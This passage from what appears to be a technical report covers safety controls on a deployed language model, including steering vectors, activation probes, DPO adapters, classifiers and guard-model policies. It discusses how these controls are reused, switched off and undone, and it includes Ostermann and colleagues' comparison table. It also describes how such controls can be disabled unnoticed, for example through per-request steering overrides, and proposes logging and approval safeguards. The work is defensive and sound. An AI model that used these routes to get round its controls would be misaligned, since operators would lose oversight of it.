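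When a company changes models, it generally has to record new hidden states and search again for the layer and strength. Closely related models can be an exception. Ghosh and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B with vectors from Llama-2-7B-chat and report that these worked better than Llama-2-7B's own. The gap between the two Llama generations in their results shows that the same method may work much better or worse on a new model.

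An activation probe also needs retraining when the model changes, because it reads the model's hidden states. The company can keep its labelled prompts, run them through the new model and train on the new hidden states. If the probe monitors responses, the new model must also generate new ones. Kramár and colleagues found that results varied considerably between random starting points, so they trained many versions and selected the best on validation data. They chose thresholds on data from a different distribution than the test data, to avoid tuning them to the test.

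The old DPO adapter does not fit the new model either. The company can reuse its prompts, but the rejected responses came from the old model, and the new one may make different mistakes. The company should first check whether the new model already refuses to write fake reviews. If it doesn't, the company has to generate new responses, train a new adapter and rerun the full tests.

A text classifier can be reused when a company replaces its model, but the threshold may need to change. Suppose the classifier checks every sentence and wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of the old model's harmless answers. If the new model's answers are twice as long, it will wrongly stop about 0.2 per cent, even if it is just as accurate on each sentence. The company therefore has to recalibrate the threshold on the new model's answers. System prompts can also be reused, though the new model may follow them differently.

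### What switching off leaves behind

If a court suspends the law, the company can restore the old behaviour by no longer adding the vector, ignoring the classifier's verdicts or no longer selecting the separate adapter. The base model's weights have not changed, and some servers can make the switch in microseconds. If the company deployed merged weights, it has to load a saved copy of the old 16 GB model, usually with a restart. This restores the old weights exactly. Ostermann and colleagues rate fine-tuning as hard to reverse because going back requires retraining from the base model, but that is true only if nobody kept the old version.

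A company can similarly undo a change to a policy file by restoring the previous text, which gives the guard model the same instructions as before. The effect of removing a rule that has always been in the policy is less predictable, as the deletion test shows.

Switching off a control does not change text already in a conversation. Suppose a steered model refused a customer's request for a review yesterday, and steering was then switched off. If the customer continues the conversation today, the refusal is still in the prompt, and the model may refuse again because it tends to continue in line with earlier text.

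The KV cache can also preserve the effects of the old setting. If the operator removes a vector halfway through a 400-token answer, the last 200 tokens still attend to keys and values that the model computed while steered. Later turns can reuse those keys and values. Clearing the cache or changing the cache salt prevents this, but the server must then reprocess the conversation. At the 0.095 ms per token measured earlier, reprocessing a 4,000-token conversation delays the next answer by about 0.4 seconds.

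Reprocessing the conversation removes the old hidden states, but the old text remains until the operator deletes the affected answers or starts a new conversation. The operator also cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent. If the company trains a later model on its chat logs, the old refusals may influence that model's weights.

Later fine-tuning can weaken trained refusals by accident. A company that trained its model to refuse to write fake reviews has to retest those refusals after every round of training. The same training can shift the hidden states that steering vectors and probes rely on, but it doesn't change a separate text classifier.

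### Ostermann and colleagues' eight criteria

Ostermann and colleagues compare ways to adapt a model on eight criteria, including reversibility. They rate a method + on a criterion if studies commonly demonstrate the property, − if studies regularly report it as a limitation or cost, and 0 if the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task.

| Criterion | Prompting | Fine-tuning and RLHF | LoRA | Steering: averaged differences | Steering: learned edits | Steering: sparse autoencoders |
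|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (stable results on similar inputs) | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation (works in new settings) | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity (little effect on other behaviour) | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability (changes can be combined) | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
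| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

The fine-tuning column covers full DPO training, and the LoRA column covers DPO adapters that are kept separate from the base model's weights. The comparison leaves out classifiers, which do not adapt the model.

The ratings summarise published work instead of new experiments, and Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive". For example, the plus for specificity in the first steering column rests partly on a loss of only 2 to 4 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that would not detect the weakened refusals described in the previous section. The paper lists side effects on unrelated behaviour as an open problem. Its definition of reversibility covers only lasting effects on the model, so it excludes old text and cached keys and values.

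### When a control is too easy to switch off

An operator who can remove a control in microseconds can also remove it by mistake, for example by setting a steering strength to zero for a test and forgetting to restore it. Some software, such as IBM's steering plugin for vLLM, also lets each request override the server's settings. A bug in one application could then turn off steering for that application's users while tests of the main service still pass.

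Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering complicates attribution and accountability because operators can apply it at run time without changing the weights. If the assistant writes a fake review, nobody can tell afterwards from the weights whether the vector was active. Replacing merged weights is slower, but it leaves a new model file and usually a record of the restart.

The company can reduce this risk by logging the model version, adapter, vector, strength, policy version and classifier threshold with every response. It can require a second person to approve any change that weakens a control. It can also test each application every few minutes by requesting a fake review, and alert an engineer if the assistant writes one.
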